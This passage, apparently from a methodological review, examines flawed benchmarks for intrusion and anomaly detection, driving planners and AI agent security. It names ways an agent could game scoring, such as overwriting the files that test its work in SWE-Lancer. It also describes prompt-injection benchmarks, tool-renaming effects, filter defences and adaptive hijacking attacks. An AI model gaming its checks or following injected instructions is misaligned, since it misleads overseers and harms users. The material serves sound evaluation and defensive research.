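The conversion also introduced duplicate rows. In 2009, Tavallaee and colleagues reported that duplicates made up about 78% of the training table and 75% of the test table. Many came from attacks that flood a machine with near-identical messages. A detector that recognised one such flood was credited for it many times, while a rare attack hardly affected the score. Tavallaee and colleagues removed the duplicates and published the result as NSL-KDD. It still describes the simulated air force base, so the underlying traffic is no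 more realistic.

CICIDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, offered newer traffic and attacks. In 2021, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen retraced how the dataset was made, from raw packets to finished table, and found errors in the traffic generation, the grouping of packets into connections, the calculated features and the labels. For example, the software closed its record of a connection too early and counted the leftover packets as a new connection. They rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the data.

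### SWaT and WADI

SWaT's data came from a working plant, so it has no simulated visitors. Its problems are mostly in the labels and in differences between its two recordings. WADI, also from iTrust, covers a small water-distribution network and has similar problems. Wagner, Michels and colleagues (2023) examined both in *TimeSeAD*.

Labels mark when an attack takes place, but its effects on a water system can last longer. Suppose an attacker drains a tank for ten minutes and the plant needs an hour to refill it. A detector that keeps its alarm on for the full hour is right that the plant has not recovered, but 50 minutes of that alarm count as false under the labels. Wagner and colleagues found readings in WADI that changed only after the labelled attack had ended. Another reading jumped to values it had never reached in the training data and apparently stayed there.

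They also found that normal readings drift, although detectors that learn from the attack-free recording assume that normal operation looks the same in the test recording. In SWaT, the normal readings of at least one sensor clearly differ between the two recordings, and in both datasets the readings change drastically in the second half of the test. A detector may raise alarms there because the plant has changed, even if no one is attacking it.

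One labelled event in SWaT lasts nearly ten hours, although Goh and colleagues described attacks of up to an hour. In *Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Sehili and Zhang (2023) report a median event length of 7.5 minutes and call the long event the easiest to detect. When they reran a published neural network on SWaT, it reached an F1 of 0.82 but detected only 11 of the 35 attacks they counted.

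Sehili and Zhang also point out that SWaT's two sets of labels, a column in the data and a separate list of start and end times, do not match. WADI has a 2017 and a 2019 version, which differ in length and in their share of anomalies.

Later researchers have proposed corrections. Some adjust the attack times or delete attacks that did not have their intended effect on the plant. Others drop the sensors that drift most, though they don't all drop the same ones. Another proposal is to shorten the ten-hour event to the median length, which lowers the F1 of every detector tested that way. Sehili and Zhang advise against this because it may create new artefacts. Each correction is reasonable, but papers apply different ones, so two SWaT scores may be based on different sensors, labels and attacks.

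Wagner and colleagues conclude that results on SWaT and WADI are highly unreliable and that neither dataset is suited to evaluating anomaly detectors. Sehili and Zhang would keep both datasets, but want a single agreed version of each, with some test labels withheld on an independent server. That would end the confusion over versions, but someone would still have to decide when each attack's effects ended.

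### Four flaws in time-series benchmarks

Detecting attacks in sensor readings is a special case of finding anomalies in time series, which are measurements taken at regular intervals. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) inspected four popular collections of such series, including ones from Yahoo and NASA. They identified four flaws and argued that most of the series had at least one.

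The first flaw is triviality. Wu and Keogh called a series trivial if a single line of basic code could separate its anomalies from the rest, for instance by flagging every jump above a certain size. Of Yahoo's 367 series, 316 (86.1%) were trivial. They chose the best settings for each series separately, with the answers known, so they had not built a detector that would score 86% on new data. Still, the result suggests that these series give a complicated neural network little chance to show an advantage over simple methods.

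The second is an unrealistic density of anomalies. In a few NASA series, a single anomaly fills more than half of the test data.

The third problem is wrong labels. A popular dataset of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that stand out as much, including Independence Day and a large protest march, and they attribute the "marathon" anomaly to the clocks changing that day. A detector that found only the unlabelled events would score zero, even though it had detected real anomalies.

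The fourth flaw is run-to-failure bias. Machines often run until they break, so the anomaly tends to come at the end of the recording. A program that always flags the last point has an excellent chance of being right.

Wu and Keogh urged researchers to abandon all four collections and published a replacement with exactly one anomaly in each time series. They had asked for contributions on social media and by writing to hundreds of research groups, but received none.

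Sehili and Zhang accept most of this but not the objection to the density of anomalies. They argue that real anomalies are rare, but a test needs many varied ones to measure a detector reliably. In SWaT and WADI, engineers caused the anomalies on purpose and kept them out of the training data. They consider density a problem mainly if the training data also contain many labelled anomalies, which a real operator would not have.

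The strength of this reply depends on the measure. Adding attacks to a test makes an estimate of recall more reliable and needn't affect the false alarm rate, but F1 depends on how common anomalies are. A detector that catches 99% of anomalies and raises false alarms on 5% of 10,000 normal points has an F1 of 0.95 if the test also contains 5,000 anomalous points, and 0.28 if it contains 100. A test with many anomalies can therefore compare detectors fairly and still greatly overstate the share of alarms that would be genuine.

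Liu and Paparrizos, in *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), object to the replacement as well, because nearly all real datasets contain more than one anomaly and marking only the most prominent one leaves others unlabelled. They would also keep some trivial cases, because sophisticated methods sometimes fail on them. Their collection has 1,070 series from 40 datasets. For part of it, they kept the 40% of series on which existing detectors did best, taking high detection performance as a sign of good labels. This may favour anomalies that existing methods can already find.

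### Renaming the tools in agent tests

The wording of an AI agent test can produce artefacts, because the model reads the names of its tools before it acts. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) renamed tools in three benchmarks and ran agents 28,904 times, keeping the harmful action, the user's task and the scoring rule the same.

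Agent Security Bench offers the agent a malicious tool, usually with an alarming name such as "DNSPoisoning". Karamchandani and colleagues substituted neutral names such as "DNSConfiguration". MCPTox hides its malicious instruction in the description of a tool with a harmless name, so they gave that tool an alarming name instead. AgentDojo has no malicious tool because its attacks misuse ordinary ones, so the researchers gave an alarming name to a tool that the attacker needed.

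| Benchmark | New tool names | Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | Neutral | GPT-5-mini | 36.7% | 48.3% |
| Agent Security Bench | Neutral | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% | 34.1% |
| MCPTox | Alarming | GPT-5-mini | 32.0% | 21.0% |
| MCPTox | Alarming | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | 4.9% |
| AgentDojo | Alarming | GPT-4o-mini | 22.7% | 22.2% |

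The largest changes are well beyond chance. On MCPTox, two sets of runs with identical inputs differed by about two points on GPT-5-mini.

A further test on MCPTox casts doubt on the idea that alarming names lower attack success by warning the agent. The alarming names were also longer than the originals and capitalised differently. When Karamchandani and colleagues tried harmless names with matching length and capitalisation, attack success on GPT-5-mini still fell by 8.5 of the 11 points seen with the alarming names. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the harmless names had almost no effect. They planned a similar control for Agent Security Bench but dropped it because only 10 of 30 candidate names passed a blind check that they still described the same function.

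The result's meaning depends on who would choose the tool names in practice. If an attacker supplies the malicious tool, they can easily give it a harmless name, so Agent Security Bench understates the danger by about 12 or 13 points. If the names are just the benchmark designer's choice, the score is partly arbitrary.

When Karamchandani and colleagues renamed a tool in AgentDojo, attack success hardly changed, with a plausible range from a fall of 3.7 points to a rise of 2.5. This is good evidence that this kind of rewording does little harm there, but it comes from one older model and the four attacker goals that required the renamed tool. AgentDojo is sensitive to other wording, since Debenedetti and colleagues roughly halved attack success against GPT-4o by addressing it as a different model. After the renaming, utility fell by 5.4 points on tasks that needed the tool, but Karamchandani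 and colleagues treat this as only suggestive because utility also rose by 5.2 points, for no known reason, on tasks that didn't need it. They did not test whether renaming changes which model or defence performs best.

### Scoring errors in ten agent benchmarks

Faulty scoring code can cause larger errors than wording. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten widely used agent benchmarks, most of which measure ability rather than safety. Seven had scoring that could accept wrong results or reject right ones, and seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant skill or could not pass even with it. Zhu and colleagues then used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites through real vulnerabilities.

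| Benchmark | Fault | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the files that test their work | 100% is possible with no task solved |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Lenient text matching and an unchecked AI judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
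| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench | A command in the log counts as an attack even if it never ran | 32.5 points too high |

The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show what an agent could score by exploiting the fault, not how far published scores were off. Still, a GPT-4o agent scored only 35% on τ-bench's airline tasks, less than an agent that did nothing. The errors for KernelBench, OSWorld and CVE-Bench were measured on the work of real agents.

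The direction of an error matters for a safety claim. The fault in CVE-Bench made agents look more dangerous than they were. A fault like OSWorld's in a test of hacking ability would make agents look less dangerous, and a developer might release a model because of a score that was low only because the test was broken.

Testbed errors can be simple to fix. During trial runs of CVE-Bench, agents kept succeeding at one type of attack, which made Zhu and colleagues suspicious. They found that the agents could reach a supposedly protected server directly. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10 points.

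### Shared faults and shared scrutiny

On a shared testbed, a fault like the simulated base's missing visitors can raise many detectors' scores at once, and the results in different papers then seem to corroborate one another. About 55 of the 609 industrial detector papers used SWaT. Their results all depend on the same ten-hour event and the same drift, so they are much weaker evidence than results from 55 separate plants would be.

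Faults in a testbed also affect the methods people develop on it. Three of Mahoney and Chan's earlier detectors made many of their detections by flagging unfamiliar source addresses. Anyone developing a method on the DARPA data had good reason to keep this rule, although it would be nearly useless on a public web server.

However, heavy use also helped bring about these audits. McHugh chose the DARPA evaluation because he knew of no other large-scale attempt at an objective comparison. Mahoney and Chan could measure the artefacts and remove many of them because they had the recordings. Wu and Keogh could not comment on the private datasets in their field, and noted that some papers don't show a single plot of them.

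Even a popular testbed may go unexamined. Dozens of papers had compared methods on the New York taxi record, which fits on one screen, but as far as Wu and Keogh knew, nobody had reported its faults. They suspect that some researchers run a program on the data and look only at the score.

Practice changes slowly after an audit. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, were still complaining of unsuitable datasets and flawed scoring four years after Wu and Keogh's audit. But there are some signs of change. *PaAno* (2026), which introduces a new anomaly detector, uses Liu and Paparrizos's collection and drops point adjustment, a lenient scoring rule that had been standard in the field.

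## Trivial methods that match the best published scores

Besides auditing the data, researchers can find out what a benchmark measures by running a method that plainly lacks the skill it is meant to test. If random guesses score as well as the leading detectors, a high score is no evidence that a detector can recognise attacks, though the leading detectors may still be good at it.

Matching the best published score means less if the trivial method has some skill. When a simple rule about normal water levels matches a large neural network, both may be detecting real attacks. In that case, the result refutes only the claim that the network's complexity helped. How much the result means therefore depends on what information the trivial method had.

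### How point adjustment rewards guessing

Point adjustment is a scoring rule for attacks that last many time steps. If a detector raises an alarm at any time step of a labelled attack, the rule counts every time step of that attack as detected. It leaves alarms outside attacks unchanged, and precision, recall and F1 are then computed as usual.

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the rule along with a detector that monitors web-service figures such as page views and orders. The reasoning, according to *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021), is that a single alert during a fault is enough for people to start repairs. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues,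 2025) adds that plain scoring is too harsh on a detector whose timing is slightly off, especially when nobody knows exactly when an anomaly began. Both arguments also apply to a water plant.

The rule is flawed because a single alarm during a long attack earns credit for detecting the whole attack, while a false alarm counts as only one mistake.

Suppose a recording has 100,000 moments, of which 12.2% belong to attacks that each last 300 moments, making about 41 attacks. A detector flags 1% of all moments at random, without using the data. The chance that it misses every moment of a given attack is 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so it flags at least one moment in about 95% of the attacks.

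| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack moments counted as detected | 122 | about 11,600 |
| Attack moments counted as missed | 12,078 | about 600 |
| False alarms | 878 | 878 |
| Precision | 12.2% | 93.0% |
| Recall | 1.0% | 95.1% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

An operator would receive 1,000 alarms from this detector. About one in eight would occur during an attack, and the operator would have no way to tell which. A reader who saw only the adjusted precision of 93% would think that nearly all of them occurred during attacks.

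More generally, if the detector flags a share p of moments, each attack lasts L moments and attacks fill a share a of the data, then:

Adjusted recall R = 1 − (1 − p)^L

Adjusted precision = aR / (aR + (1 − a)p)

When L is large, a detector can flag very few moments and still hit nearly every attack, so both figures approach 100%. The effect is much weaker for short attacks. If the attacks in the example lasted ten moments each, the same random detector would have an adjusted F1 of only 0.16. The rule therefore inflates scores more on datasets with long attacks, such as SWaT.

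### Random scores and simple models on SWaT

Kim and colleagues compared random scores with seven published detectors on five datasets. With point adjustment, the random scores beat all seven detectors on SWaT, WADI and two NASA datasets. On WADI, the random scores reached 0.965, while the best published detector reached 0.855 and the next best 0.506. Three of the seven detectors beat the random scores on the fifth dataset, a set of server records in which anomalies are rarer and last 90 time steps on average.

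Without point adjustment, random scores did badly everywhere. But Kim and colleagues found that another trivial method, an untrained neural network, did well. Many detectors try to reproduce the sensor readings and treat a large error as a sign of an anomaly. An untrained network's output is always close to zero, so its error is about the size of the readings, which tends to be large when an anomaly pushes a sensor to an extreme. On SWaT, this network had an F1 of 0.789, better than five of the seven published detectors. One of the seven, the graph deviation network (GDN), which learns how the sensors relate to each other, beat the trivial methods on four of the five datasets, so the research had made some progress.

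Sarfraz and colleagues ran a similar comparison with more recent detectors and more simple methods. The simple method that did best was principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique that finds the main patterns in which the sensors vary together. Sarfraz and colleagues kept the 30 strongest patterns from normal operation and scored each moment by how much of its readings those patterns could not reproduce. These are some of their F1 scores on SWaT:

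| Method | With point adjustment | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.963 | 0.218 |
| Anomaly Transformer (deep network) | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| MERLIN (searches for unusual stretches) | 0.934 | 0.217 |
| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 |
| GDN (deep network) | 0.866 | 0.810 |
| Size of the readings | 0.847 | 0.782 |

Point adjustment ranks random scores first. It also ranks MERLIN, a published method, well above PCA, although MERLIN does no better than chance without the adjustment. A detector that raised an alarm constantly would get an unadjusted F1 of roughly 0.218 on SWaT.

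PCA's lead over GDN is less secure. Sarfraz and colleagues set each detector's alarm threshold at the value that gave the best F1 on the test data. They disliked this practice but followed it because the published studies had. A plant operator could not do this without knowing the attacks beforehand, so every figure in the table is a best case. They also tried up to three ways of scaling each method's errors and reported the best. Depending on the scaling, PCA scored between 0.756 and 0.833, and GDN between 0.685 and 0.810. On a measure that needs no threshold, GDN scored slightly higher, 0.762 to PCA's 0.744. The two are best regarded as level, even though GDN is far more complicated.

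To find out what the deep networks had learned, Sarfraz and colleagues then trained a simple linear model to imitate each network's output and used the imitation as the detector. On SWaT, the imitation of GDN had an F1 of 0.808, compared with 0.810 for GDN itself. The imitation of another network, TranAD, had an F1 of 0.800, compared with 0.799 for the original. Anything the networks had learned about the plant that a linear model couldn't imitate contributed almost nothing to detecting these attacks.

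One very long attack in SWaT contains about 63% of the attack samples, which may explain why so many different methods get similar unadjusted scores. A detector that flagged all of that attack and nothing else would have an F1 of 0.77. Eight of the methods that Sarfraz and colleagues tested score between 0.77 and 0.79.

### Four rules for a water plant

In *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022) built four detectors that an engineer could easily understand. One checks whether a sensor's value is outside its normal range, and another whether the value changes too fast. A third checks whether a device stays in one state for too long or too short a time. The last counts how often each value appears within a set period. Each detector learns its limits from normal data, separately for each sensor or actuator, then doubles the width of the permitted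 range to allow for noise.

Together the four rules detected 27 of SWaT's 36 attacks, and the range check alone caught 23. Wolsing and colleagues found twelve complex detectors whose published results listed the attacks they had caught. These detected 25.0 attacks on average, ranging from 13 to 32. The best complex detectors therefore catch some attacks that the rules miss, but the rules missed no attack that all twelve caught.

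The rules raised 23 false alarms on SWaT, compared with 37 and 14 for two complex detectors that Wolsing and colleagues ran themselves. The combined rules had an F1 of 0.78 without point adjustment, while TABOR, the strongest of the three complex detectors in this comparison, had 0.82.

Wolsing and colleagues left out seven of the 51 sensors and actuators because they did not keep to the patterns seen in training. This gave the rules some advantage. Other studies of SWaT often do the same, but an operator could not, because identifying which ones to leave out requires looking at the test recording.

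One of their results also supports the original case for point adjustment. The rule about fast changes caught 25 attacks, more than any of the other three, yet its unadjusted F1 was 0.01. It raises an alarm only when a reading jumps, so it misses nearly all of the rest of a long attack. An operator might find it very useful, even though unadjusted F1 would rank it below random guessing.

If such rules work, SWaT's attacks must mostly be easy to spot. They can still be realistic. Wolsing and colleagues mention an attempt to poison a Florida city's water in which the attacker raised the level of sodium hydroxide about a hundredfold, which a range check would probably have caught. But an attacker who knows about the range check can stay within it, and we can learn little from good results on SWaT about how well a complex detector would catch such an attack.

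The four rules also did better than three complex detectors on each of three further datasets. On HAI, which covers power generation and storage, the rules caught 86% of attacks, while the complex detectors caught 4%, 4% and 70%. Wolsing and colleagues adapted the complex detectors to the new data themselves, and the detectors' inventors might have got better results from them.

### The measures that replaced point adjustment

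Kim and colleagues proposed a compromise called PA%K, which credits a whole attack only if the detector flags more than K% of it. PA%K is the same as ordinary point adjustment when K is 0 and plain scoring when K is 100. On SWaT, a trained network's F1 averaged 0.88 over all values of K, compared with 0.41 for random scores. Other researchers introduced measures that give credit for alarms close to an anomaly, or that need no threshold.

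Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random scores could also do well on the data published to replace the flawed collections, mainly Wu and Keogh's 250 series, each with a single anomaly. Lyu called a measure gameable if a detector with no skill could reach 90% of the best real detector's score on at least a quarter of the series.

With one attempt per series, none of the eleven replacement measures was gameable. The weakest was affiliation F1, which rewards alarms near an anomaly, but a random attempt succeeded on only 11% of series. For PA%K and most precision-based measures, a random attempt succeeded on 2% of series or less.

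The results changed when Lyu made many random attempts and kept the best, as a researcher might rerun a network with different random starting values and report the best run. Keeping the best of three attempts was enough to game affiliation F1. With the best of 41, random scores succeeded on 98% of series, compared with about 76% for the old point-adjustment rule.

Measures based on the ROC curve became gameable after 9 to 11 attempts. The area under this curve is the chance that a detector gives a random anomalous moment a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, but results vary widely when a series has only one anomaly, so the best of many guesses can be very high. Precision varies much less by chance: if anomalies fill 0.34% of a series, about 0.34% of random alarms will be correct, and a few more attempts hardly change that. Most of the precision-based measures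 and PA%K stayed between 6% and 14% even with 41 attempts.

Lyu repeated the test on five more collections and found the same broad pattern, with exceptions. Almost no measure was gameable on the server records, where the real detectors were strong. On the NAB collection, 41 attempts were enough to game even some precision-based measures, including the one that Liu and Paparrizos recommend for their own collection. Lyu did not test SWaT or WADI.

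The test with many attempts is also harsher than most real cases, because Lyu picked the best attempt separately for each series. If a researcher chose one lucky run for a whole collection, good and bad luck would largely cancel out across the series. Picking the best attempt matters most for datasets that consist of a single recording, such as SWaT.

### Driving without cameras

In a similar case from self-driving car research, the scoring rule was only part of the problem. nuScenes is a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Researchers use it to score planners, which take in camera images and predict the car's path over the next three seconds. The planner never controls the car. Its score depends mainly on how far the predicted path is from the one the human driver took and how often the predicted path would hit something.

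In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network that received no images. Its input was 21 numbers representing the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The paths it planned were on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's. Two leading camera-based planners, VAD and UniAD, averaged 0.37 and 1.03 metres.

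The command contained part of the answer because it was derived from the recording of what the driver did next. If the car moved more than two metres to the left in the following three seconds, the command was to turn left. Other studies derived commands this way too. Without the command, the small network's error was still only 0.35 metres.

VAD had fewer collisions, at 0.14% against 0.19%, but Zhai and colleagues point out that the difference is two or three cases among 4,819. The collision check was also faulty. Its grid of half-metre squares was so coarse that it counted about 2% of the human drivers' own paths as collisions, although no one had hit anything.

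Zhai and colleagues called their network an impractical toy that could not drive a real car. It scored well because a car's recent motion usually predicts its next three seconds. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) reported in their reply, *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, that the cars in nuScenes drive straight 73.9% of the time.

Li and colleagues removed the list of recent positions used in the first experiment because it came from a human driver and no competing planner used it. They kept the speed, acceleration, turning rate and command. They also used a finer collision check and added a measure, the share of predicted paths that cross the edge of the road.

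| Planner | Distance from driver's path | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Network with own motion only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

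The original result therefore held after the correction. On the two established measures, camera-based planners matched the blind network only if they also received data on the car's own motion. Li and colleagues then gave one of these planners, VAD, blank images. It could no longer recognise anything around it, but its planned paths hardly got worse. When they set its speed input to 100 metres a second, the paths became wildly impractical.

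The new measure shows some benefit from seeing the road. UniAD left the road about half as often as the blind network, even though the blind network stayed closer to the human driver's path on average. The dataset already contained information about the planners' abilities that the usual measures didn't capture.

Designers of later benchmarks responded to these findings. According to *Driving on Memory* (2026), NAVSIM leaves out scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed, and it scores progress, comfort and compliance in a short simulation instead of measuring distance from the driver's path. A network given only the car's own motion is no longer competitive on NAVSIM. The survey *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes NAVSIM as the standard test of this kind since 2025, but nuScenes still had the most reported results.

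Full simulation, in which the planner controls the car and other traffic reacts, can distort scores in a different way. On the nuPlan benchmark, a simple hand-written driving rule scored higher than planners trained on data. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, warns that the comparison may be partly unfair because a similar rule controlled the simulated traffic.

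### A simple filter for AI agents

For AI agents, the closest equivalent is a simple defence that reduces attack success to almost zero on the main prompt-injection benchmarks. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) placed a second language model, the Sanitizer, between the agent and its tools. The Sanitizer receives the user's request and each tool result, and rewrites the result to remove anything that looks like an injected instruction. The agent sees only the rewritten version. The Sanitizer used the same prompt on every benchmark and involved no training.

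They tested it on AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench, InjecAgent and τ-bench. The last of these measures how well agents serve customers, so they had to add attacks to it. With GPT-4o as the agent, the results were:

| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Sanitizer | Utility without attacks, no defence | Utility without attacks, Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% | 83.0% | 74.1% |
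| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| InjecAgent (basic attacks) | 8.3% | 0.3% | Not measured | Not measured |
| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim perfect security on all four benchmarks, which is clearly wrong for Agent Security Bench, where 16.3% of attacks still count as successful. They attribute this to the benchmark's scoring, which counts any use of an attacker's tool as a successful attack. Some of those tools do nothing harmful, so the filter lets their results through.

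They also built the Minimizer, a filter that removes unnecessary private information from what the agent sends to its tools. By itself, it reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 18.2%. Adding it to the Sanitizer did not reduce attack success further, since that was already zero, and it lowered utility without attacks to 58.4%.

The Sanitizer is easy to build, but it detects attacks far better than a random detector. It uses a capable language model to read every tool result, and that model is good at noticing messages that order the agent to drop the user's task. Its success shows that such a model can easily recognise AgentDojo's standard attacks. CaMeL, a much more elaborate system that restricts what the agent can do with untrusted data, matched the Sanitizer's attack success rate of zero, and two other published defences were below 1%, so AgentDojo can hardly distinguish these defences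 by security, though it can still distinguish them by utility.

While testing the filter, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found faults in three of the benchmarks. In some AgentDojo cases, the injected text replaces information that the user's task requires, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent cannot complete the task even if it ignores the attacker. Some utility checks are also very strict. In one Slack task, the agent must send someone a summary, and the check fails if that person receives two messages instead of one. This strictness is partly deliberate, since Debenedetti and colleagues meant to count a task under attack only if the injection had no side effects. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues fixed both problems, the utility of an undefended GPT-4o agent under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. In papers that used the original version, the benchmark may therefore have caused some of the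 failures attributed to attacks.

The faults in Agent Security Bench were more serious. The agent is supposed to choose its own tools for each step, but the benchmark adds the attacker's tools to the selection whether or not the agent chose them. Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose from the full set, which still included the attacker's tools. Attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3%, so most of the measured weakness had come from the benchmark.

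The benchmark's measure of utility was also flawed. The tools return fixed answers whatever the agent asks, and the benchmark only checks whether the agent called the right ones, in any order. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters got a perfect score by calling every available tool at every step.

InjecAgent doesn't measure utility, so it can't show when a defence makes the agent useless. On τ-bench, for example, an existing injection detector brought attack success to zero, as the Sanitizer did, but cut the agent's utility without attacks from 51.7% to 6.9%. InjecAgent's attacks are also weak by now, and the enhanced versions succeeded only 3.8% of the time against GPT-4o, less often than the basic ones.

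Bhagwatkar and colleagues released corrected versions of AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. They would keep the revised AgentDojo, but still advise against using Agent Security Bench or InjecAgent for future security results. They want benchmarks to let the agent choose its tools, keep the information a task needs, check whether the user's goal was met, and report attack success along with utility both with and without attacks.

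Bhagwatkar and colleagues also call for stronger attacks, because fixing the scoring doesn't make the injections harder to recognise. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 0% of the time against the Sanitizer and 0.47% of the time against PromptArmor, another filter based on a language model. When they tried more deceptive injections on the Slack tasks, followed by adaptive ones, total attack success rose to 30% for the Sanitizer and 75.5% for PromptArmor.

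## Experiments with withheld and adaptive attacks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues wrote injections to get past their own filter. The tools, the user's tasks and the scoring code stayed the same, so the rise in attack success came from the attacks alone. Experiments like this show how much a good score depends on the particular attacks in a testbed.

Researchers can test an industrial detector against a type of attack withheld from its training data. For AI agents, they mostly use adaptive attacks, because anyone who knows about a defence can rewrite an injection to evade it.

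### Leaving attacks out of training

Kus and colleagues used the Morris gas data to test three detectors that learn from examples of attacks: a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees; a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between normal and malicious packets; and a BLSTM, a type of neural network. All three came from one 2018 paper, whose results other researchers had already reproduced. Kus and colleagues wanted a larger sample, so they wrote to the researchers behind four more papers. They received one reply, which said that the main author had left the laboratory. They then tried to rebuild those detectors themselves but could not reproduce the published scores.

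They used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into five equal parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until each part had served as the test set. They then changed the training data in two ways.

The "all but one" design removes every example of one kind of attack from training and measures how many of that attack's packets the detector still catches. The "only one" design keeps a single kind of attack in training, along with the normal traffic, and tests the detector on all the others. Each design covers the seven attack categories and the 35 individual types, one at a time, which makes 5 × 42 = 210 training runs per detector.

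The worst result came from malicious commands that change the equipment's settings. The random forest caught 97.8% of these packets after normal training, but only 2.2% when the category was missing from training. The neural network's recall for commands that change the equipment's state fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. Detection of false sensor readings declined less, although the support vector machine caught only 39.6% of the more plausible ones when it had not trained on them.

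Detection of one attack category, commands that interfere with the network protocol, hardly fell when the category was withheld from training. The random forest still caught 100% of these attacks and the neural network 99.9%, but the support vector machine caught only 54.1%.

The "only one" design helps explain why. Every Modbus message has a function code, a number that identifies the type of request. The protocol attacks and the reconnaissance attacks both use codes that never occur in normal traffic, and the reconnaissance attacks were still in the training data. A detector could learn from them that an unfamiliar code indicates an attack. When Kus and colleagues trained the random forest or the neural network on just one of these two categories, it generally detected most of the other, and sometimes all of it. So although the protocol attacks were withheld, the training data already contained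 the feature that made them detectable.

The attacks on settings had no such counterpart in another category. Many of them come in pairs that tamper with the same value, so removing one type at a time usually did little harm because the other type in the pair remained. Removing the whole category removed both types.

Adding five more attack categories to the training data barely helped the random forest detect plausible false sensor readings. It caught 55.0% of them when crude false readings were the only attacks it had trained on, and 55.8% when it had trained on all six other categories.

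The dataset's labels are a poor guide to how new a withheld attack is. Three attack types are described as "random value" attacks on the pressure reading. Two of them report absurd pressures, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, while the third mostly stays within the plant's normal range. All three detectors did much worse on the third type when they had not trained on it. Training the random forest on the third type alone helped it recognise the absurd readings, but training it on the absurd readings did not help it recognise the plausible ones.

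None of this would have been visible in the precision scores. The neural network's precision fell by at most 1.6 points when attacks were missing from training, and the other two detectors' precision rose slightly.

Kus and colleagues conclude that the detectors had mostly learned the signatures of particular attacks, as older rule-based systems do. The evidence is strong for these detectors and this dataset, but it covers only one laboratory pipeline, and removing a whole category is a severe test. New variants of familiar attacks are probably more common than new categories, and when they removed single types, recall fell only slightly for most types in five of the seven categories. The choice of withheld attack also affected which detector looked best. The support vector machine was the weakest of the three on false readings but the strongest on the withheld commands to change settings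 or state.

A detector trained only on normal operation cannot memorise attacks, but an attacker can try to make an attack look normal. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested four published detectors that monitor a plant's physical process. They replaced the sensor readings with artificial ones, including patterns that broke the physical rules a detector was supposed to have learned. Three of the detectors lost much of their recall, and the fourth resisted. The three detectors' good scores on the original attacks had therefore not shown that they had learned how the plant behaves. The test assumes that the attacker controls the sensor readings, as Goh and colleagues did when they attacked SWaT.

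### Attacks written for one model

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran an early adaptive test on AgentDojo. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes the test, which used an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models on the benchmark. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

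CAISI's staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the Workspace tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Success on the held-back tasks shows that the attackers had not simply fitted their wording to a few user requests. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, which they were not designed for.

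The upgraded model resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor. A developer who compared the two versions on the standard benchmark would have seen a real improvement, but that improvement was little evidence that the model could resist attacks written afterwards.

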